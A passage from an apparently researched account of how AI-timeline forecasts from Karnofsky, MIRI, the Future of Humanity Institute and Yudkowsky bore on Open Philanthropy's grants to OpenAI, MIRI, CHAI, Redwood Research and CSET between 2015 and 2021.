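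Karnofsky relied most on the judgement of three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were close friends of his and early in their careers. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. The three had spent months on a document about "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that seem important and that people can do, but that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy invited them and three other young researchers to a meeting at its offices, and all six then refined the document.

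The list did not seem especially long, although the group might have missed things. Several problems looked as if they might share a solution or be solved by better versions of existing methods. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where one can name slow steps in advance. Taken together, the views of the people working on the document suggested a chance of at least 10% within 20 years, the figure he published.

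Karnofsky said that a longer and more varied list of problems, or lower odds from the advisers, would have lowered the figure. The survey and the computing trends could also have lowered it if they had pointed to much later dates. The figure was therefore open to evidence in principle, but outsiders could not check the parts that mattered most because he published neither the list nor anyone's individual estimate. He admitted that he did not expect the post to convince many readers.

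### How far milestones moved the forecast

Karnofsky used AI milestones in this argument as evidence about how general the new methods were. Some people expected each ability to need its own specialised method, so that progress would come piece by piece, while others thought a few broad methods might be enough for almost everything. Karnofsky believed that nobody could rule out either view, but that recent progress had strengthened the second. His main example was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

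He included a list by Dewey of results that the technical advisers thought had impressed or surprised specialists:

- In the ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs, the best team's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. (This is how often the right label is missing from a program's five best guesses.) A trained person scored 5.1%. The largest single improvement came in 2012, when a deep network cut the error by 9.4 percentage points, against about 3 in a typical year.
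- On a standard set of recorded telephone calls, error in transcribing speech fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep networks, and to about 8% by 2015.
- In 2015, a single deep learning system reached roughly human performance across many Atari games without special tuning for each one.
- AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in 8 of 10 games in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol in 4 of 5 in March 2016.

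The Atari result is the most direct evidence of generality, because the same system learned many games. AlphaGo, the most famous of the four results, is weaker evidence. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether its win should have surprised anyone, given the hardware and investment involved. He thought the results together left open a real possibility that deep learning, plus one to three further breakthroughs of similar breadth, would be enough for transformative AI.

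These results very plausibly raised the forecast by influencing the advisers' judgement, but nobody can say by how much, because Karnofsky had published no earlier number. In September 2016, he wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had "significantly changed" his mind during 2015 about how soon to expect transformative AI, but he gave neither his earlier estimate nor his reason for the change.

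The closest thing to an earlier forecast is Open Philanthropy's shallow investigation of AI risk, a brief first look at the cause from August 2015. It described the timing of high-level machine intelligence as highly uncertain, and the largest risks as probably at least a couple of decades away. That view is compatible with giving transformative AI a 10% chance within 20 years, since anyone who does so also thinks it will probably take longer. Part of the change during 2015 may have been that Karnofsky became confident enough to put a number on a vague possibility and defend it.

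Open Philanthropy had set out much of the argument for starting early in the report of its investigation, which came before it published a probability. It argued that a mature safety effort might need to be under way years before advanced AI, and that building one could take a long time. It also argued that extreme uncertainty favoured preparation when the danger was plausible and the stakes were so large.

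Muehlhauser found that when he persuaded people to change part of their reasoning about AI timelines, such as how to extrapolate from decades of very little investment in AI, their overall estimates rarely changed. He wondered whether the reasons they gave had affected their estimates at all, and had the same doubt about his own forecasts. If such reasons have no effect, it is hard to trace a forecast to particular evidence, because a forecaster could cite ImageNet and AlphaGo for an estimate that would have been the same without them. Karnofsky's list of things that would have lowered his estimate is some evidence that his reasons did affect it, but developments were never unfavourable enough to test this.

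### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In his September account, Karnofsky said his biggest change of mind was about what experts believed. He first met the argument that AI might be dangerous in 2007, through people associated with MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He found it interesting, but very few people with relevant expertise endorsed it, so he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. In a long critique of MIRI in 2012, his best guess at the missing counterargument was that future AI could be a "tool", which answers questions, rather than an "agent", which acts in pursuit of goals.

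Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. Open Philanthropy began its investigation in January 2014. That June, Karnofsky wrote that the field's inactivity was probably a mistake rather than a justified decision to wait, and that if so, he hoped to make the cause a priority. He wrote this almost two years before he published the 10% figure, which fits his later claim that AI risk would probably have been a focus area even without that estimate.

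Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared later in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher using anything like his own argument about tools. A conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, then removed most of his remaining belief in hidden counterarguments. In 2015, Open Philanthropy described the conference as "a major update".

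The book and the conference changed his view of whether experts had already answered the argument, and neither was a capability milestone. This is difficult to fit into any of the four accounts. Anticipation comes closest, since Open Philanthropy was preparing for AI that didn't exist yet, but his reason for preparing was not a prediction of when it would arrive.

AI progress during these years also made the technology look more dangerous to Karnofsky. As he learned about deep learning and reinforcement learning, and saw the excitement around them, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people would struggle to understand how such systems reached their decisions. He had previously considered both unlikely. A funder who sees more danger could spend more even if her timeline did not change, so a record of changing timelines would miss this effect.

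Contrary to the direct-response account, publicity nearly discouraged Open Philanthropy from funding AI risk. After a bestselling book, a widely signed open letter and Musk's $10 million, Karnofsky feared that AI risk was no longer neglected, and that it had stopped being a good cause just as he saw the case for it. The Future of Life Institute then invited research proposals for Musk's money. It received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million, and planned to award about $6 million in the first round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because the good proposals were worth more than the available funding, a reason that did not involve a forecast.

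Open Philanthropy then hired Dewey, who had worked on the call for proposals, to survey the field. He was working with Open Philanthropy on a trial basis by the end of 2015, several months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The match therefore can't be why Open Philanthropy entered the field, although it may have helped make AI a higher priority than the other causes in the spring of 2016.

### Twenty-five conversations and a possible echo chamber

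Karnofsky ended his second post with a list of reservations. One was that he might be in an "echo chamber", and that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community had made him too sure that AI mattered. This was a serious possibility, since the 10% figure came mostly from friends. The 2015 investigation was not a separate check, because Amodei and Steinhardt had advised on that too. Its passage on starting a safety effort years ahead drew on a conversation with Amodei. In September, Karnofsky considered whether his social circle had influenced him more generally. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had much closer ties to the community. He decided that his social circle had been a factor, though a relatively minor one.

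To test the plan on outsiders, Open Philanthropy approached AI researchers it did not already know well, and tried especially hard to reach sceptics. By 6 May it had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers in private laboratories. Karnofsky reported finding fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, but most had spent little time on the subject.

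A few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the 25 who did were probably less sceptical than the field. Researchers also have some reason to be polite to a foundation that may soon fund their area. General support from people who had barely considered the risks is very weak evidence on whether 10% was the right number. Still, the conversations could have turned up a decisive objection and didn't, so Karnofsky's conclusion that they made him slightly more positive about the cause seems about right.

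Karnofsky also admitted that it might be futile to predict or prepare for something so distant and poorly understood. AI researchers had been badly overoptimistic before. Muehlhauser reviewed the history and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance that he would have believed the early forecasts at the time. He accepted the risk of being wrong again because he thought a funder should sometimes back projects that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal.

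He tried to show that his 10% was more than a refusal to rule something out. He thought there was a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and he gave the same odds to a single highly effective drug against many cancers. He also thought his AI estimate was very unlikely to drop below 10% without another 6 to 12 months of investigation or some new information.

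He responded to the worry about futility by favouring work that would be useful in many different futures, above all increasing the number of capable people in the field. That made the plan less sensitive to errors in the forecast.

### What earlier fields suggested

The 20-year window and the plan to build a field both depend on how long fields take to grow. Open Philanthropy was already looking for historical examples in May 2016, but it didn't publish its main study until April 2017, so the findings could guide how it built the field but not whether to start. Muehlhauser chose the cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* partly because they resembled work on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016.

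He looked most closely at bioethics. Foundations and public bodies spent roughly $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, paying for research centres, workshops, visiting scholars and a journal. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. Doctors had largely left the subject alone, so government commissions and courts turned to bioethicists for advice.

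This was a success for early field-building in the sense that the funders paid for experts before courts and medical schools were asking for them. But the money followed the technology, since heart transplants and research scandals had begun to raise the ethical questions in the 1960s. The AI equivalent is closer to a funder who responds to an early milestone and is ready for later ones than to one who acts on a forecast alone.

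Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, took longer than bioethics. It began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 and had become the dominant economic outlook in the United States and Britain by 1980. Muehlhauser credited a patient strategy of supporting academics and writers, whose ideas were ready when the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited the alternatives. He also gave a lot of credit to luck, and even more to the businesses and wealthy people who stood to gain from the policies and helped pay to promote them. A field without such backers might not be able to repeat that success. A funder who thinks AI may arrive in 20 years has enough time if building a field takes as long as it did for bioethics, but is already late if it typically takes 42 years.

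Cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) stayed small. Their advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser was very unsure whether this had kept the fields small, since the ideas may not be feasible. In 2016, Karnofsky similarly feared that exaggerated media coverage would turn AI researchers against the subject of AI risk, and he wanted leading AI researchers to take a central part in the safety work.

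Muehlhauser's main practical finding was that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as fellowships, conferences and professorships, often work. But he chose his cases partly for the quality of the available histories, and fields that failed early are less likely to have good histories, so the true success rate may well be lower than his examples suggest.

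## The short forecasts of 2017 and how organisations acted on them

A year after Karnofsky published his figure of at least 10% by 2036, some people close to Open Philanthropy expected AI much sooner than that figure implied. A participant in a December 2025 online discussion referred to "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". As participants remembered it, a couple of leading machine learning researchers who worked on safety had begun to argue that AGI might be about five years away, because they thought existing methods would achieve a great deal if scaled up. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, had also frightened people.

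The dates only partly support this memory. At least one organisation had announced shorter timelines by April 2017, and DeepMind didn't present AlphaZero until December, so AlphaZero can't have started the scare, though it may have prolonged it.

### Eight curves at the Future of Humanity Institute

In the same discussion, Ord disclosed that he had run a forecasting exercise in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, though not its director, Nick Bostrom. Each person drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each future year, without seeing the others' curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

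The median of these answers is 2034, then 17 years away, and it stays there if any one person's answer is removed. The mean is about 2041 because the two latest dates raise it. Ord was one of the three people who answered 2034. Another participant in the discussion remembered his median in 2017 as 15 years, or 2032, which mildly supports the 2034 figure.

This evidence was published eight years after the exercise and rests on Ord's own records. He offered it in reply to Yudkowsky's charge that Oxford effective altruists had held overly long timelines, so he had a stake in the answer, though he included the medians of 2054 and 2079, which don't help his case. The forecasts came from eight researchers, not a funder, and nothing in the exercise connects them to a grant. The nearest link is another recollection from the discussion, that many people at the time, including close advisers to Open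 Philanthropy staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years.

### What MIRI changed

*2017 Updates and Strategy*, published on 30 April 2017, reported that MIRI's senior staff now considered shorter timelines more likely than before. It gave no median estimate. MIRI's researchers disagreed among themselves, and their combined estimate still put "medium-to-high probability" on no AGI by 2035. But on average they gave moderately more probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier.

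MIRI listed four reasons, of which only AlphaGo was a capability milestone. The others were that AI had become more exciting and better funded, that leading groups now openly aimed at AGI, and that these groups looked more likely to make money. MIRI's staff were impressed that fairly general algorithms, given a lot of computing power, had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within months, though they did not think AlphaGo contained a large new idea. They concluded that AI might need fewer conceptual breakthroughs to rival people in other domains.

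MIRI said the new forecast changed its plans in two ways. It put more weight on its relationships with existing laboratories and safety groups, because it expected fewer important newcomers to have time to enter the field. It also favoured research that might produce results sooner and would apply to systems resembling the machine learning of the time. That year it directed its outreach mainly at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and planned fewer events like its earlier summer workshops. The shorter timeline therefore moved MIRI away from broad field-building, a shift that Cook and Corlouer's later model of capacity would broadly support.

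MIRI also said it had already been moving in both directions for other reasons. It had cut back on general outreach after the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made closer work with researchers at the laboratories look more worthwhile. The forecast seems to have sped up a change that was under way.

MIRI's budget is even harder to attribute to the forecast. MIRI expected to spend about $2.25 million in 2017, up 29% from $1.75 million in 2016, but it had raised $2.29 million in 2016, compared with $1.58 million the year before. It could have afforded the increase even if its timelines had not changed. At the end of 2017, its fundraiser brought in $2.5 million from 358 donors, including projected matching funds.

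MIRI began new lines of research in 2017 and kept them private, partly because it feared that publishing could bring AGI closer and leave less time for safety work. By the end of 2020, MIRI had reported that they had "largely failed". Its staff had considered the research exploratory from the start, so its failure is not good evidence that the forecast behind the shift was wrong.

### A steady forecast at Open Philanthropy

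Dewey, speaking for Open Philanthropy in 2017, gave the same forecast as Karnofsky had, a chance above 10% of transformative AI by 2036. He kept the end date fixed so that transformative AI would not be "20 years away" every year. The organisation had, however, changed how it used the forecast. It increasingly believed that it could do the most good if timelines were short, and a major test for any project was whether it would help if AGI arrived within about 20 years. This reasoning resembles Cotton-Barratt's argument for giving early arrival extra weight, and it can redirect grants even if the forecast stays the same.

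Dewey gave other reasons for keeping AI a priority. Few new funders had appeared despite the publicity, and AI researchers had been easier to interest in safety than he expected. He wanted transformative AI to arrive in a world where people had already spent careers on its risks and criticised each other's work. He thought universities already had people with the right skills for technical safety, but admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure" how to build a field for questions about how governments and companies should behave.

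Dewey's plan for that autumn included a fellowship for PhD students. He argued that training them was among the best preparations even for early AGI, because they already had many of the skills and could start on the problems at once. That is reasonable if AGI is 15 years away, but if it is five years away, a student who began in 2017 would finish at about the time it arrived. The fellowship therefore suits a funder planning for AGI in 10 to 20 years better than one who had accepted the most alarming forecasts.

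Individuals were also getting advice to act on shorter timelines. In early 2018, Ray Arnold wrote up conversations with the safety researcher Andrew Critch in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*. In 2016 Arnold had estimated 25 to 100 years, but he now thought ten years plausible and thirty quite likely. He told readers that their estimates should probably be shorter too, and that anyone waiting for something concrete before taking the risk seriously should stop waiting.

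### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

Arnold's readers could point to AlphaGo as something concrete, but Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such event would ever settle the matter. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

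Yudkowsky attributed this to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that no AI result short of AGI would have this effect, and gave five arguments against waiting for such a result.

The first came from Stuart Russell, who argued that if astronomers saw an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start planning immediately. Anyone who preferred to wait should have a schedule showing what to start and when.

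The second was that even inventors often fail to see their own breakthroughs coming. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. The third was that the date depends on what the leading project knows, and most experts are not part of it. The fourth was that researchers tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools, even though a student in 2017 could probably do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

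Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that confident forecasts of late arrival rested on any model of progress. He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose Winograd schemas, a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems were then scoring 50% to 60%, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months, one reached about 70%. His prediction still held, but it was much closer to failing than he had probably expected.

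Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which 352 researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable in 121 years. When the survey asked instead about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 44 years. One commenter offered a milder explanation than careless guessing. The respondents asked about occupations had just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations" than for any of them.

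Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo's win as an inconclusive sign that AGI was near. He thought that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had mostly shown that chess was easier than people believed. AlphaGo used more general methods, which made him think that human learning might be easier to match than he had supposed. But anyone could still say the same of Go as of chess, and nobody could prove that such a win comes ten years before AGI.

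The essay urges people to act early but gives little support for acting on a particular date. Yudkowsky thought that confident predictions of timing were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He argued that nobody could rule out early arrival, which is a reason to start work whether one's median forecast is 2034 or 2079. He had also seen that MIRI donors who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" when that year came.

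A commenter illustrated the idea with a twenty-sided die. If you roll until you get a 1, then before every roll, including the last, you should expect to need 20 more. The 1 comes without warning, even though the forecast was correct. If AGI worked like this, a funder would have no reason to change her spending when a new result came out. But AlphaGo changed MIRI's forecast and Yudkowsky's own views, so neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky treated AI progress as quite that uninformative.

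### Testing the argument

Grace (2021), who runs surveys of AI researchers, objected that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. She described a rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing. The person alone got up to investigate, but people sitting with actors still stayed put. She agreed that fear of embarrassment makes groups too slow to respond, but thought concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people are willing to look silly early. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her argument, lists climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons as risks that people came to take seriously without a single moment of agreement.

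Open Philanthropy's history fits Grace's description better, because Karnofsky changed his mind over several years rather than after a single event. If concern builds gradually, a funder who wants more evidence will not necessarily wait forever. She can decide how much evidence is enough and allow for the likelihood that her peers are hiding their worry.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, suggested watching for "canaries", specific achievements that would warn of human-level AI. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* replied that this works only if there is ample time between the warning and the arrival. That objection applies more to a funder who plans to train PhD students after the warning than to one who only needs to move money between existing groups.

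ChatGPT's release later partly tested Yudkowsky's essay. He had written that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be AGI. One reader pointed out that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation, so either it was AGI or this part of the essay was wrong. Britain announced a £100 million taskforce within five months of the release, while experts still disagreed about how close AGI was. Yudkowsky was right that the disagreement would continue, but he seems to have underestimated how much people would do despite it.

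### Forecasts held in confidence

Discussion of short timelines was often private. In 2019, Riceissa, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked whether MIRI's leaders held much shorter timelines than they stated publicly. One person replied that a "hush" had fallen over the subject around the time of the Future of Life Institute's second AI conference, in January 2017, and that well-informed people had often advised against sharing information about timelines since then. The reply mentioned Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

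The same person worried about an *information cascade*, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. When a British train is cancelled, a few passengers see the new platform on the board and fifty follow them. If belief in short timelines spreads this way, ten frightened people may have only one person's evidence between them. The same doubt applies to Ord's exercise, in which five of the eight medians fell between 2032 and 2035. The participants could not copy one another's curves that day, but they were colleagues who could have discussed the subject for months.

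Others in the thread thought MIRI had been fairly open. They pointed to its 2017 strategy update, the fire alarm essay and a March 2016 remark by Yudkowsky. He had refused to name a year for AGI, but said that, judging by his actions, he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. Riceissa had already read these statements and found they didn't sound like the private ones.

Yudkowsky's remark also shows how hard it is to infer a forecast from what somebody does. He explained that he had set his lower limit partly because he could do very little in under eight years. Similarly, a funder who only makes grants that take a decade to produce results may believe that AGI is a decade away, or may not know what else to fund.

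Secrecy could make an organisation's AI timelines look shorter or longer than its staff privately believed. An organisation that needs donations may benefit from hinting at alarming forecasts, and outsiders can't check reasons that it doesn't disclose. A foundation that fears looking foolish or encouraging a race to build AI may publish a milder forecast than its staff believe.

Open Philanthropy's public statements from 2016 and 2017 can't show whether the scare changed its forecast. A grantmaker whose estimate for 2036 had risen from 15% to 50% could have given the same talk Dewey gave. The steady public figure therefore isn't clear evidence that the milestone left the funder's forecast unchanged. Dated internal estimates might settle the question and also show whether timelines affected that year's grants to OpenAI and MIRI.

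## The reasons given in grant writeups and strategy documents

Open Philanthropy published reasons for the grants it made to OpenAI and MIRI in 2017. The grant writeups on its website ranged from one sentence to several thousand words. They date from around the time of each decision, but they are second-hand, because a colleague of the grant's investigator usually wrote the text. The investigator then reviewed it, and the recipient's staff read it before publication.

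### A grant for the case where AI arrives early

OpenAI, then a two-year-old non-profit, asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal, which it explained in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Open Philanthropy would give OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and oversee safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and thought the case for the grant depended on it.

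It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and were advancing the state of the art. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit best. It hoped to use a position inside such an organisation to encourage safety research, make the subject more respectable, and help shape policy discussions if transformative AI began to look near.

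Open Philanthropy discussed timelines when it explained the size of the grant. It thought AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)", and that OpenAI would then quite likely have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Cotton-Barratt had made the same argument about hours of research rather than influence over a laboratory. Open Philanthropy gave no probability or median year, did not suggest that its forecast had changed, and cited no AI result.

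Open Philanthropy also gave a reason that didn't depend on a forecast. It found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to many different situations. A board seat is useful even to a funder who has no idea when to expect AI. The forecast helps explain why Open Philanthropy would pay so much more for a partnership with a laboratory than for academic research, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's timeline had shortened.

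The explanation is also incomplete, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged when it wrote that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be a leading laboratory. That judgement has held up well, but outsiders in 2017 had reason to want an independent assessment.

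One critic, Hoffman (2017), suspected other motives in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, which he suggested was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. An anonymous commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined, which slightly supports Hoffman's premise. But even if OpenAI mainly wanted an endorsement, Open Philanthropy could still have wanted the seat for the reasons it gave.

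### A grant for an academic centre

Open Philanthropy had given a very different explanation in August 2016, when it granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) lists the same sum, dated 29 August. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives field-building as the main reason. A centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, let those already interested spend more time on it, and help establish the subject within mainstream AI research. Open Philanthropy's unfinished study of earlier fields suggested that successful philanthropists had very often funded new academic centres.

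It also thought highly of Stuart Russell, who would lead the centre. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about, and he had a good reputation among his colleagues.

Much of the rest concerns money. Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. His smaller grants included $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had already committed most of that money or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. Its own grant came to about $1.1 million a year, well short of what Russell could use.

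In the writeup's only numerical forecast, Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. The writeup gave no date for advanced AI and mentioned no recent AI result.

Even so, AI timelines probably affected this grant. Open Philanthropy had talked with Russell several times about funding his work, but talks about a new centre became more concrete only after it made AI a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky's May 2016 forecast was one reason for that priority. But he said he would have made AI a focus area anyway, so Open Philanthropy might well have funded Russell without the forecast, perhaps later or with less money. The writeup mentions the decision to prioritise AI only in a note on process.

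### Larger grants with shorter explanations

The possibility of transformative AI within 20 years, which favoured the grant to OpenAI, had counted against MIRI. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 (the date given in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*), despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed five recent results that MIRI had submitted, and eight outside academics reviewed those that MIRI was willing to share with them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

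Open Philanthropy therefore turned down a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave MIRI some money because it might have misjudged the research, few others worked on the problem, MIRI might bring more people into the field, MIRI could use the money, and MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. It thought any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one that would most accurately signal its attitude, including to other donors. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received to date.

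In October 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two reasons. First, an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. Neither reason was AlphaGo or the shorter timelines MIRI had announced that April, although the dates might suggest a connection.

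Open Philanthropy renewed its support earlier than planned because of a favourable review rather than a new timeline forecast, so the date of a grant isn't enough to establish why it was made. On balance, its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years from February 2019, including money added that November. According to its writeup, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and the basic pros and cons were similar to those in earlier writeups. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same explanation for its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750 in 2020.

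That explanation doesn't mention that about $1.46 million of the grant came from a new donor, Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX (MIRI, 2020). Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* therefore lists only $6,243,750. Delo's share, about 19% of the grant, fits the donor-wealth account, although Open Philanthropy might have covered it if he had not.

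Other explanations also became shorter. Small grants had never needed much explanation: Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) records only that $32,000 went to work on strategic questions about AI risk. By 2021 Open Philanthropy was explaining much larger grants just as briefly. It renewed CHAI's funding with $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the 2016 amount, to expand research and student training. That year it also gave four grants totalling $9,420,000 to Redwood Research, a new organisation working on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their designers intend. Its only explanation was a description of Redwood's work. Good Ventures lists two grants worth $8,790,000, so other donors probably paid the remaining $630,000. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy gave Redwood a further $10.7 million over 18 months, again with no reason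 beyond Redwood's purpose. There were presumably fuller reasons for giving Redwood about $20 million, but they aren't public.

### Policy grants and the risk of doing harm

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that would advise governments on AI and other technologies. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy based much of its case on the centre's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it called the grant the best chance it expected to have for some time to fill one of the most important gaps in the cause, and attributed the grant's size partly to the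 long commitment that a new centre needs.

The closest thing to a timeline is Open Philanthropy's expectation that demands for government action would become more frequent if AI research kept progressing quickly in the coming years. It wanted good advice to be available by then. This combines two of the accounts, since Open Philanthropy expected governments to respond directly to AI progress and paid for advisers in advance.

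But the funder also thought the grant might be premature, because people understood too little about advanced AI to give useful advice, perhaps, and drawing attention to the subject could bring harmful early regulation. Those worries make most sense if the funder was unsure how soon governments would need advice.

Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, a press account, presented the grant to CSET as support for a neglected cause. Open Philanthropy's own 2019 writeup did not use the term "transformative AI". Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published while Joe Biden was president-elect, cites CSET as an example of how the funder hoped to improve the outcome of transformative AI, a purpose that someone reading only the 2019 writeup would miss. That purpose may have seemed too strange to put first when introducing a think tank to national security officials.

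According to the review, Open Philanthropy might hesitate to spend on AI policy, whatever its timeline, because it often did not know whether a policy goal, such as tighter regulation in the US and Europe, would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. It called this "sign uncertainty" and gave the example of a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.

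Good regulation might be more urgent if AI arrived sooner, but an earlier date would not show which regulation was good. The funder therefore favoured research into that question, training and advice for officials, and broad field-building, such as scholarships for people who wanted to work on AI policy. It gave no more specific date for the relevant AI capabilities than "the coming decades".

A footnote lists 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly about AI governance. Of these, 17 date from 2020 and only two from 2019, though one of the two is the $55 million grant for CSET. Open Philanthropy wrote that annual spending in this area varied greatly with staff time and especially with the opportunities it happened to find. That statement was not about 2020 in particular, but such variation makes a year's count of grants poor evidence of what its staff believed about timelines. The increase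 in 2020 therefore may not have been a response to an AI result or a new forecast.

### The 2021 request for proposals

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to propose alignment projects using deep learning systems. It offered up to $1 million for up to two years, with a deadline of 10 January 2022. The online series *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* presents four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, understanding the inner workings of neural networks, and making AI truthful and honest.

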